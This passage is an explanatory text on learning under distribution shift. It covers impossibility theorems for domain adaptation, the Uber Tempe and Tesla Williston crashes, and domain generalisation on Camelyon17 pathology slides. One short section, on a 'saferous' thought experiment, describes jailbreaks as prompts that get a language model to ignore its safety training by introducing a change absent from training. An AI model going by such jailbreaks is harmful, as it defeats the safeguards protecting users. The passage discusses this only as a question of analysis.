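Any learner receives the same data in both cases, so it produces the same classifier. Suppose this classifier assigns label 1 to 70% of the deployment inputs and label 0 to the rest. Its error is 30% if the true labels are all 1 and 70% if they are all 0. Whatever the split, the two errors add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

The classifier can depend on which random sample the learner draws. Every possible sample leads to an error of at least 50% in at least one of the two cases, and each sample has the same probability in both cases because it contains no deployment labels. So in at least one case, the learner has at least a 50% chance of drawing a sample that leads to an error of at least 50%, roughly what tossing a coin for each input would give.

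This gives the first theorem. For any ε > 0, there are a training distribution and a set of deployment inputs such that, for every learner and any amount of data, some labelling rule satisfies covariate shift and has λ ≤ ε, yet the learner's error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The theorem applies to thresholds and to broader families, including linear classifiers. Faster computers would not help, because the missing information is not in the data. The proof assumes that the learner labels every input, so it does not cover learners that can abstain.

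The second theorem drops the assumption of a small joint error and keeps that of a small distance. The interleaved points now cover the whole range, with 500 training inputs at 0.001, 0.003 and so on, and 500 deployment inputs at 0.002, 0.004 and so on. Every training input has label 0. Two thresholds disagree on the inputs between them, and any such interval contains almost equal numbers of training and deployment inputs. The distance d is therefore only 0.002, although the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would help only if it could separate points this close together. The deployment labels could again be all 0 or all 1, so the argument that the errors add up to 100% still applies.

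Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting, because assuming it cannot replace a small distance or a small joint error, and the learner doesn't need the assumption when both are small.

### The term nobody can measure

In the second construction, λ is 0 if the deployment labels are all 0, because a threshold of 0 then classifies every point correctly. If they are all 1, λ is 1, the worst value possible for this family. The data are the same in both cases, so λ cannot be calculated from them.

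*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds a term like λ in all the main bounds and calls it "nonestimable", since quantifying it usually takes at least some labelled deployment data. Without a value for λ, a low training error and a small measured distance do not bound the error in deployment.

Labels from deployment are therefore far more valuable than extra unlabelled inputs. In either construction, one labelled deployment example would show which of the two problems the learner faces. Real problems have more than two candidate labellings, but a modest sample is still enough to bound a classifier's error. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 500 randomly chosen, labelled deployment examples, a fixed classifier's true error is at most 5.5 percentage points above its measured error, with 95% confidence. Collecting these examples is difficult for a cyber-physical system because someone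 has to do it before the system is safe to deploy.

### When the supports overlap

Importance weighting requires the training distribution to cover every deployment input, and the interleaved points break this condition completely. Coverage alone would not help the developers, because, as Ben-David and colleagues point out, one could give every missing input a tiny probability in training. An input with a one in a billion chance of appearing is technically covered, but a training set of a million examples will almost certainly not include it.

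A stronger condition is that no deployment input is too rare in training. Let C be the smallest value of p_source(x) / p_target(x) over all deployment inputs. Under covariate shift, Ben-David's slides give a simple bound:

R_target(h) ≤ R_source(h) / C

The pedestrian detector trained on 10% night images but ran at night half the time, so C = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Its training error was 3.8%, so its deployment error could be at most 3.8% / 0.2 = 19%, and it was actually 11%. Developers who know C can compute this bound without a deployment sample. If fog is missing from the training set, C is 0 and there is no bound.

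The bound is also weak when no candidate fits the training data well. In the original threshold example, C is 0.1 and plain training has an error of 10%, so the bound is 100%, and the deployment error does reach 100% if the deployment labels are all 1.

Developers might hope to do better if they know that some candidate is perfect in deployment. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, showed that this can take an enormous amount of data, even under covariate shift with C at least 1/2 and a very simple family of candidates. If there are |X| possible inputs, there is a family for which no learner can reach an error of ε with probability 1 − δ unless the two samples together contain at least

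√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X| )

examples. Black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels have 2¹⁰⁰ possible values. With ε and δ both 0.1, the formula gives about 870 trillion examples. The square root is familiar from the birthday problem, in which a group of 23 people has an even chance of containing a shared birthday, although there are 365 days. Samples much smaller than the square root of |X| probably have no inputs in common, and then the learner is back with something like the interleaved points.

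The family in this theorem was chosen to be difficult, so the figure doesn't predict results for real images. In some settings, Ben-David and Urner also found learners that need little more than the minimum amount of data, and most of it can be unlabelled deployment inputs, which are usually cheaper.

Another solution is to assume that nearby inputs usually have the same label. This assumption rules out labellings that alternate between neighbouring points, which made importance weighting fail. A learner can then give each deployment input the label of its nearest training example. But Ben-David's slides give a guarantee for this method in which the part of the error that depends on sample size shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/(k+1)), where m is the number of training examples and k is the number of features. With ten features, halving that part takes about 2,000 times as many examples, and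 a camera image has far more than ten features.

Sometimes a learner needs deployment inputs, even with unlimited training data and good coverage. The 2020 survey describes a case with three points in a line, where the outer two have label 1 and the middle one has label 0. A linear classifier can split the line only once, so it must get one point wrong. In training all three points are equally common. In deployment one of the outer points never appears, and the best classifier misclassifies that point. A learner that has seen no deployment inputs has to guess which outer point is missing, and a wrong guess means an error of 50%. Developers who don't know their deployment distribution are in the same position. A richer classifier would avoid the problem here, but engineers often need a restricted one for speed or so that people can read its rules.

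### Matching the distributions by force

The error bound inspired a popular family of methods that transform the inputs to make d small. One part of a neural network learns features, called an invariant representation, whose distribution is the same in training and deployment, and another part learns to predict labels from them. A standard method trains one network to produce features from which a second network can't distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs.

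This reduces the first two terms of the bound, but it can increase λ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one-dimensional inputs. Training inputs lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. Deployment inputs lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that assigns label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 labels every training and deployment input correctly.

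Suppose we now add 1 to every training input and subtract 1 from every deployment input. Both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, but label 1 belongs to the upper half in training and to the lower half in deployment. Every classifier's two errors now add to 100%, so any reduction in training error raises the deployment error by the same amount. The transformation has raised λ from 0 to 1, but developers without deployment labels would see only a low training error and a distance of zero between the distributions.

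Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, found a similar problem when the network only has to choose between two features. Suppose, for example, that every pedestrian in the training images is in shade and every signpost is in sunlight, while in deployment it is the other way round. Half the images in each set show shade, and half show a human shape, so either feature has the same distribution in both sets. Either one also predicts the training labels perfectly. In deployment, however, a classifier that uses shape is always right, while one that uses shade is always wrong. A person knows that the word "pedestrian" refers to the shape, but the network cannot learn this from the data.

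Matching features also causes errors when the labels have different frequencies. Suppose 10% of training inputs and 50% of deployment inputs have label 1. With perfectly matched features, any classifier predicts label 1 equally often in both. If it does so 10% of the time, it must be wrong about at least 40% of deployment inputs. At any other rate, its training and deployment error rates still sum to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this sum. Their bound is much looser here, at about 7%, but it also covers features that match only approximately.

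They looked for this effect by training networks to read handwritten and photographed digits from three data sets with different digit frequencies. In all four tests, accuracy on the deployment data rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the training data kept improving. Stopping at the peak would have preserved most of the benefit, but finding the peak requires labels for the deployment data.

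### Are these contrived cases?

With a real camera, training and test images don't alternate like odd and even numbers. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that a few hard problems don't show that domain adaptation fails in general. It proves that efficiently learnable problems remain learnable when the covariate shift is bounded, though they could easily need orders of magnitude more data. Ben-David and colleagues agree that adaptation works in practice. Their theorems concern whether a developer can guarantee in advance that it will work, and a method that usually works may still lack that guarantee.

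The odd and even points are artificial, but the same problem arises with real images. Two camera images are almost never identical, so a deployment image is rarely in the training set. Labeling it requires some assumption about how labels carry over from similar images. The surgical programs in the previous section had this problem when they moved from phantoms to tissue.

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, study the average case instead of the worst case. They assume that problems come from a known distribution over problems, so rare, difficult cases have little effect on the average. The best learner then computes the probability of each labelling, given the data, and chooses the most probable label for each input. Some uncertainty about the labels usually remains, and they prove that it sets a minimum average error for every learner.

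Suppose that, after seeing the data, a developer gives the all-ones labelling a probability of 90% and the all-zeros labelling 10%. The best classifier predicts 1 everywhere, and its average error is 10%. But in any single deployment, its error is either 0%, with probability 90%, or 100%, with probability 10%. As with the unknown share of night driving, an engineer responsible for a single fleet can't rely on the average, and would also want to know where the 90% came from.

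### No free lunch, and the appeal to simplicity

Most people would favour the all-ones labelling in the first construction because it is simpler. It gives every point above 0.9 the label 1, while the other labelling alternates from point to point. Can a preference for simple rules provide the missing guarantee?

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) starts from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learner beats chance on every possible problem. For example, suppose a learner must guess a rule that assigns one of the numbers from 0 to 18 to each of those same numbers, and has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit these examples, and for each number from 0 to 18, exactly one nineteenth of those rules send 0 to it. Two of the rules that fit are f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0, and the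 remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after division by 19, which sends 0 to 9. Averaged over all the rules that fit, no learner does better than chance on unseen inputs.

The counting argument is a more extreme version of Ben-David and colleagues' argument. It allows any rule, whereas they needed only two labellings and could make the joint error small in both cases.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the past success of simple rules does not by itself justify expecting them to work on the next problem. A list of past problems and the rules that solved them is itself a data set, and by the same counting argument it is logically compatible with any rule for the next problem. Some preference therefore has to come from outside the data. Evolution does not get around this, because natural selection can only favour creatures that did well in earlier environments.

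Their preferred starting point is Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of every possible computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. A program's length depends on the programming language, so they measure it relative to the information a learner already has, including any software and data it can look up. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of about 2^(−ℓ). Since the mixture contains every program, the probability it gives to any sequence of labels is at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that program gives. Taking logarithms,

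loss of the mixture ≤ loss of the program + ℓ

Here the loss on each label is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the predictor assigned to the correct label. If a 20-bit program predicts the labels perfectly, the mixture loses at most about 20 bits in total, however long the sequence. Guessing 50–50 would lose 1,000 bits over 1,000 labels. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a rival predictor can beat the mixture by a wide margin only if its code already contains information about the labels to come.

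The simplicity assumption therefore gives developers a principled way to choose between labellings that fit the same data. It also guarantees that no method they could realistically use would predict much better. In the interleaved example, it favours the all-ones labelling, so it also favours importance weighting.

The guarantee from Ebtekar and colleagues compares predictors with each other. It does not show that the simple labelling is the true one, and the best available predictor may still be wrong about most deployment inputs. They acknowledge that "we cannot be sure that the world adheres to any structure". A preference for short programs could also favour the classifier that fails. In the example of pedestrians in shade, that classifier tests brightness, which takes a much shorter program than testing for a human shape.

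Other obstacles make the result hard to use for a machine that acts. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. A total loss of 20 bits is small over 1,000 labels, but it allows two predictions that gave the true label a probability of only one in a thousand, and in a car one of those could be fatal. The bound also covers only predictors that state probabilities, whereas a car has to brake or not brake. If the loss is the number of wrong labels, the bound fails. One can construct a sequence on which the ideal predictor gets every label wrong, although either always answering 0 or always answering 1 would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such sequences arise naturally, but they leave a bound for this kind of loss to future work.

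Ebtekar and colleagues also apply the argument to AI safety, using a made-up word modelled on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding in deployment. Call a response "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in the training set is also saferous, so the examples fit both descriptions. They suggest that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, work by introducing such a change.

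Developers can usefully ask whether a mistake comes from the algorithm or the data. Ebtekar and colleagues mention image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If an ideal predictor with the same information would avoid this mistake, a better algorithm might fix it. Otherwise, the developers must work out what they know about birds that the training set does not contain, and add it.

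## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a pedestrian the system had not been designed to expect

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which ran the car, trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, but its software made little allowance for them. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

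The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted where the object would go. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the label affected the prediction. Most labels came with a goal. For example, the software usually assumed that a vehicle in a lane would travel along it. The software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history. If the label changed, the software discarded the history. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

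### The last six seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane of a road with a 45 mph limit, and the woman was crossing from the left. The radar first detected her when she was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
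| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the paths the software predicted for the pedestrian crossed the car's own, so it did nothing to avoid her. It then planned to steer around her on the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she had moved too far into the lane for this to work, and the software classified the situation as an emergency.

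Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator in the driver's seat could take over during this second, but the software did not alert her. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. With 0.2 seconds left, hard braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down until about a second before impact, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

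### Crossing away from a crosswalk

The software gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that someone would cross elsewhere, but only from their observed speed and only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. It never labelled the woman as one. The NTSB attributes this in one passage to her being away from a crosswalk, but in another it describes software that could identify pedestrians anywhere and failed to recognise her. The second account fits better with the path-prediction rules, which covered pedestrians away from crosswalks.

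Uber had many opportunities to collect data on pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. The training course for operators used motorised dummies to simulate them. The NTSB does not describe the classifier's training set, which may have contained few examples, but Uber could have gathered more.

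However, more recordings would not have added a goal to the software's list. Someone had to decide that a pedestrian might cross the road here, and Uber made that change after the crash. The safety engineer Ladkin (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, found the omission hard to believe and argued that a hazard identification process, in which engineers systematically list what could go wrong, would surely have caught it.

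### A label that kept changing

Better data could have helped most with the unstable label. A person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, and extra labelled examples, especially from night-time driving, might have taught the classifier to recognise the combination.

Importance weighting might not have helped, because it corrects for differences in how common an input is in training and deployment, not for how much harm an error would cause. Suppose people pushing bicycles across a road make up one in 100,000 objects in both training and deployment. Their weight is then 1, and a classifier could get all of them wrong with almost no effect on its average loss. If the developers count each of these examples 1,000 times, the examples make up about 1% of the total weight. To choose that number, the developers have to judge how harmful an error would be, which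 they can't learn from a sample of deployment inputs.

Even a much better classifier would sometimes mislabel a person, and the rest of the software would have to cope with the error.

### Predicting a path without knowing the label

The woman's path could be predicted fairly well from her movement. Based on the NTSB's measurements, she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central median 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left-hand through lane, which began about 20 feet from that kerb. She had covered 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or about 6 feet per second. At that pace she would be about 43 feet from the kerb at impact, within the car's lane, which ran from about 33 to 47 feet.

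This rough calculation assumes she kept walking straight ahead at a steady speed, but doesn't need a label. It could also have been done early enough to help. The NTSB estimates that a driver who began braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point could have stopped before reaching her.

The software could not reliably extrapolate in this way because it discarded her earlier positions whenever the label changed. As Ladkin points out, this made it impossible to have a rule for avoiding a moving object regardless of what it was. Training data could have made label changes rarer, but the software would still have discarded the earlier positions of the next ambiguous object when its label changed. Uber fixed this by keeping an object's tracking history when its label changes.

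### Acting on a doubtful label

"Other" meant that the software had not identified the object, yet it treated the object as though it were known to be standing still. A more cautious rule would compare the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the car will hit a person unless it brakes, M the cost of hitting them, and F the cost of an unnecessary hard stop. Not braking has an expected cost of pM, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, if we assume that braking prevents the collision. The car should therefore brake when

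p > F / (F + M)

If hitting someone is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should brake whenever there is more than a 1% chance that the object is a pedestrian. A classifier that reports only the most probable label leaves out that probability. It might report "vehicle" for an object with a 30% chance of being a pedestrian.

The harm from a classification error in a cyber-physical system depends on the controller, which turns labels into actions. The zero-one loss counts a pedestrian labelled as a bicycle as an error, but the error is harmless if the car brakes for both. At 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's software had the wrong label, "bicycle", but it had correctly predicted a collision and still did not brake hard.

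The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off when its software was driving because the two companies thought the systems' radars would interfere with each other. The brakes also could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, with 20 variations in the woman's movement. The car began emergency braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before the point at which Uber's software had detected the emergency. In 17 variations it slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, reconstructed the crash on a closed course and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Most of the improvement seems to have come from how the car braked,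 since it detected the danger only slightly earlier.

Removing Uber's one-second delay alone would have achieved less. If braking can increase by at most 5 m/s³, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within this limit would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph, or to the low 20s under the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted afterwards.

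Uber had introduced the delay because it worried about false alarms. Ladkin has some sympathy with this concern, since a car that often brakes for no visible reason is likely to cause rear-end collisions. Other vehicles had already run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times while the software was driving, although the NTSB does not say how many of these crashes involved unexpected braking. Ladkin also sees good reasons for switching off one of two overlapping safety systems, because engineers would otherwise have to analyse every way the two might interact.

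After the crash, Uber removed the delay and allowed hard braking even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. It also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's system could stay on.

For systems that work too fast to hand an uncertain case to a person, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend something like the dead man's switch on a train, which stops the train if the driver lets go. Uber's design relied on the operator in the situations where there was least time to react.

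### The operator and the company

Many of these problems are ordinary engineering mistakes, and the NTSB focused mostly on supervision. It determined that the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond.

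The NTSB traced other contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company had no safety division, rarely reviewed the videos of its operators, and had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. It had also done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

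This account is convincing, and it makes the Tempe crash a poor example of a failure caused by an unknowable training distribution. Uber knew about the hazard, had access to relevant data and could have fixed the software without a new statistical method.

But how well an operator supervises depends partly on how often the classifier fails. The operator was there to correct the software's errors, and research cited by the NTSB shows that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Suppose a better classifier reduces dangerous errors from 100 to 10, but the operator now misses half of them instead of one in ten. Uncorrected errors then fall only from 10 to 5. Better training data can therefore improve safety less than the drop in the classifier's error rate implies.

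### Williston: a truck the car did not detect

One of Varshney and Alemzadeh's examples is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla Model S drove under a semitrailer that was turning across its path near Williston, Florida. The car's driver died and the truck driver was unhurt, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The car was travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot, which controlled its speed and kept it in its lane, but the driver still had to watch the road.

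In Tempe, the sensors detected the pedestrian, but the software mishandled the information. Data from the car in the Williston crash contained no sign that it had detected the truck, so keeping a tracking history would not have helped. The car's emergency braking could respond to an object it had not classified, but only if both the camera and the radar detected the object.

Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, found no defect, and none of the manufacturers it contacted had designed emergency braking for collisions with crossing vehicles in cars up to the 2016 model year. The remaining option was to keep the system off roads where vehicles cross. Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software also allowed it on the road near Williston, which had junctions and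 private driveways.

Human supervision failed here too. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. It attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on the automation. During 37 minutes of automated driving, the car had detected its driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which another Tesla lost its roof when it went under a semitrailer crossing a highway.

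## Tumour slides from an unseen hospital: training for the worst case

Uber could have gathered more data on the pedestrians who crossed its test route, but a company that sells software for finding tumours may be unable to gather data from its buyers. It trains a classifier on slides from a few hospitals and sells it to others, often without having seen any of their slides. Without those slides, the developers cannot use importance weighting or domain adaptation, and can only try to prepare the classifier for hospitals in general.

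### Five Dutch hospitals

Pathologists examine stained slices of lymph node to find out whether breast cancer has spread. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, and a classifier can come to depend on colours that vary between hospitals. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built a test of this problem, Camelyon17-WILDS, as one of the ten data sets in their *WILDS* benchmark.

The dataset contains about 456,000 small square images, or patches, from 50 slides, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. The classifier has to decide whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. Half the patches have tumour there, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three hospitals supply the training data, and developers use a fourth to choose settings such as the learning rate. Koh and colleagues kept the fifth for the final test because its patches looked the most different from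 the rest.

They trained the same neural network ten times, changing only the random seed, which affects things such as the network's starting parameters. Its accuracy averaged 93.2% on new patches from the three training hospitals. At the fifth hospital it averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, so two runs could easily score 64% and 77%. Accuracy at the fourth hospital varied much less and did not predict which runs would do well at the fifth.

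Much of the drop in accuracy at the fifth hospital came from the shift between hospitals, rather than from its slides being harder to classify. Koh and colleagues tested this by moving one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, although the added slide held only about 6% of the hospital's patches.

The test set has 85,054 patches, but patches from one slide resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent examples. If the patches were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would put the margin of error for a fixed classifier at 0.4 percentage points. If each slide counts as a single example, the margin is 39 points. The real uncertainty lies somewhere in between, and even a perfect estimate for this hospital would not show how accurate the classifier would be at a sixth hospital.

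### Domain generalisation

Domain generalisation means training a model on several known distributions, or domains, in the hope that it will work on another from which no data are available. Most methods are designed to find properties that are constant across the training domains, on the assumption that they will also hold in the new one. Koh and colleagues tried three of these methods, treating each hospital as a domain. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to find features for which the same linear classifier is best in every domain. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on the domain where it is highest.

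| Method | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% |
| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% |

All three did slightly better than ordinary training at the fourth hospital and worse at the fifth. Group DRO's gap is small enough to be due to chance, but CORAL's is not.

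Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had already found something similar on a larger scale in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They used their test suite, DomainBed, to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven sets of images. In one set, for example, a classifier might learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and then be tested on sketches. They held out each domain in turn and trained 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen domains, while the specialised methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%.

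Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ordinary training also beat the best previously published results for specialised methods. They suspect this was because they used a larger network, varied the training images more and tuned the settings carefully. Some of the gains reported for specialised methods may therefore have come from comparison with a weak baseline. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not rule out that a specialised method could beat ordinary training if given the same care.

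Some later papers report gains. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) describes a method that was more accurate on unseen Camelyon17 hospitals than the others compared, when all used the same small network. But ordinary training of the original network has not improved much. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated it and got 96.6% accuracy at the training hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two unseen ones.

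### Choosing a model without target data

Developers must choose settings for every method, and training produces many candidate networks. They normally keep the network that does best on validation data, but here those data come from the wrong distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing a network. The first uses fresh examples from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and measures accuracy on it. The third uses labelled examples from the test domain, which a real developer would not have.

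The choice matters most on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes across domains.

| Validation data | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a clear advantage only if the developer can use test-domain labels to choose its settings. A paper that reported only the last row would make IRM look like a solution. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives a likely explanation. A coincidental pattern, such as colour, also holds in validation data from the training domains, so networks that rely on it score well there.

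The evidence is mixed on whether validating on a different hospital is an improvement. In DomainBed, validating on fresh examples from the training domains led to better choices than validating on left-out domains. Koh and colleagues found that validating on a separate unseen domain was as good or better for their data sets, although on Camelyon17 it still did not identify the good runs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and that any such rule assumes something about the unseen domain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the usual evaluation procedure may leak information about the test data.

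### Pathology foundation models

The biggest change since 2020 has come from pretraining. A pathology foundation model is a large network that learns general features from tens of thousands to millions of slides, mostly without labels. A developer then uses a much smaller labelled set to fit a simple classifier to those features.

*PRISM* (Koyun, 2026) tested eight foundation models on data from the Camelyon17 hospitals. It fitted a linear classifier at one hospital and tested it at another, for all 20 ordered pairs. It measured AUROC, the probability that a random tumour patch scores higher than a random normal one. The averages ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a model for everyday images, to 0.996 for Virchow2, a pathology model.

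These figures are not directly comparable with the 70.3% accuracy in WILDS. If every score at a new hospital rose by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but accuracy could fall because many normal patches might cross the threshold for "tumour". Still, a classifier that ranks patches almost perfectly after training with labels from one hospital has solved most of the problem that the 2020 network failed to solve.

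It has done so partly because the pretraining slides come from many laboratories, which makes the new hospital less unfamiliar than it would be to a network trained on slides from only three. The test slides were probably not in the pretraining data. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, checked 20 models and found only one that reported using Camelyon data for pretraining, though some developers disclose only part of their data.

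The features still carry information about the hospital. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) took the 50 patches with features most similar to a given patch's and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same hospital. Of ten models, only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, found weaknesses in all 20 models they tested. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues combined standardised stain colours with a statistical correction of the features, and accuracy still fell between hospitals.

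This information is harmful when it correlates with the label. If one hospital sends mostly malignant samples and another mostly benign ones, a classifier can score well by recognising the hospital. Averages can also hide the problem. For each patch, Grisi and colleagues measured whether similar tissue from other hospitals was closer than different tissue from the same hospital. The hospital mattered at least as much as the tissue for 9% of Camelyon patches in the best model on this measure and 99% in the worst.

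In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), further training raised the average robustness score of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, on a scale where 1 is best. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that scores level off at about 0.9. Both methods target stains and scanners, which are known in advance to vary, even if how they will differ at a new hospital is not.

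Pretraining did not help when the task itself changed. Koyun also trained classifiers to distinguish two kinds of bowel polyp and tested them on lymph-node tumours, where AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance. Nobody would use a classifier this way on purpose, but the test shows that more data from the wrong distribution can make a classifier more confident without making it more accurate. For one large model, GigaPath, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies grew from 24 to 46 points as the number of training labels increased.

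### Safety reserves

Varshney and Alemzadeh give formulas for the safety reserves they recommend. They use a symbol θ for whatever is unknown about deployment, such as the proportion of patients with a disease. R(h, θ) is the risk of classifier h if θ is the true value, and R*(θ) is the risk of the best classifier for that value. An engineer's safety factor is a ratio, which gives

minimise over h: max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)

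A safety margin is a difference:

minimise over h: max over θ of [ R(h, θ) − R*(θ) ]

Both compare a classifier with what was achievable under the same conditions. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) leaves out this comparison and minimises the worst risk itself over a chosen set U of distributions:

minimise over h: max over p in U of R_p(h)

Suppose some laboratories produce pale slides and others dark ones. Only 10% of the training slides are dark. The share of dark slides at the next hospital is θ, and the developers have three classifiers to choose from.

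| Classifier | Error, pale | Error, dark | Average in training | Worst case, θ up to 30% | Worst case, any θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 25% | 5.2% | 9.6% | 25% |
| B | 6% | 12% | 6.6% | 7.8% | 12% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Ordinary training picks A. If the developers are sure that at most 30% of slides will be dark, DRO picks B. If they allow for any share of dark slides, it picks C. Each time the set of possible hospitals grows, the guarantee for the worst hospital in it improves, but the error on a typical hospital rises, from 5.2% to 6.6% and then to 10%.

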